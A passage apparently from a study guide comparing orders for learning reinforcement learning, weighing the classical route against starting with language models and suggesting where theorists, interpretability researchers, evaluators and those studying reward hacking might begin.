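The second order is shorter mainly because it leaves out PPO. PPO is worth adding before working on a system with a critic, and would bring the total to 110 hours.

Someone who follows the classical order at ten hours a week won't train a language model until the eleventh week, and many people would probably give up before then. That order suits future theorists, people who want to design algorithms or build environments for long tasks, and people without a GPU, who can do the first 100 hours on a laptop. The background Achiam asked for in 2018 already included attention mechanisms, the main component of today's language models, so a learner who prepares properly for the older primers won't have to start again for the newer ones.

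Starting with language models suits people who are joining an existing project or want to study reward hacking soon. Those going into interpretability can stop after the first two steps and return when a question requires more. Evaluators can start with just Lambert's chapter on over-optimization and the exercise with the weak test. The main risk is trusting a single successful run, so anyone who plans to publish results from their own training should at least get as far as the ten CartPole runs.
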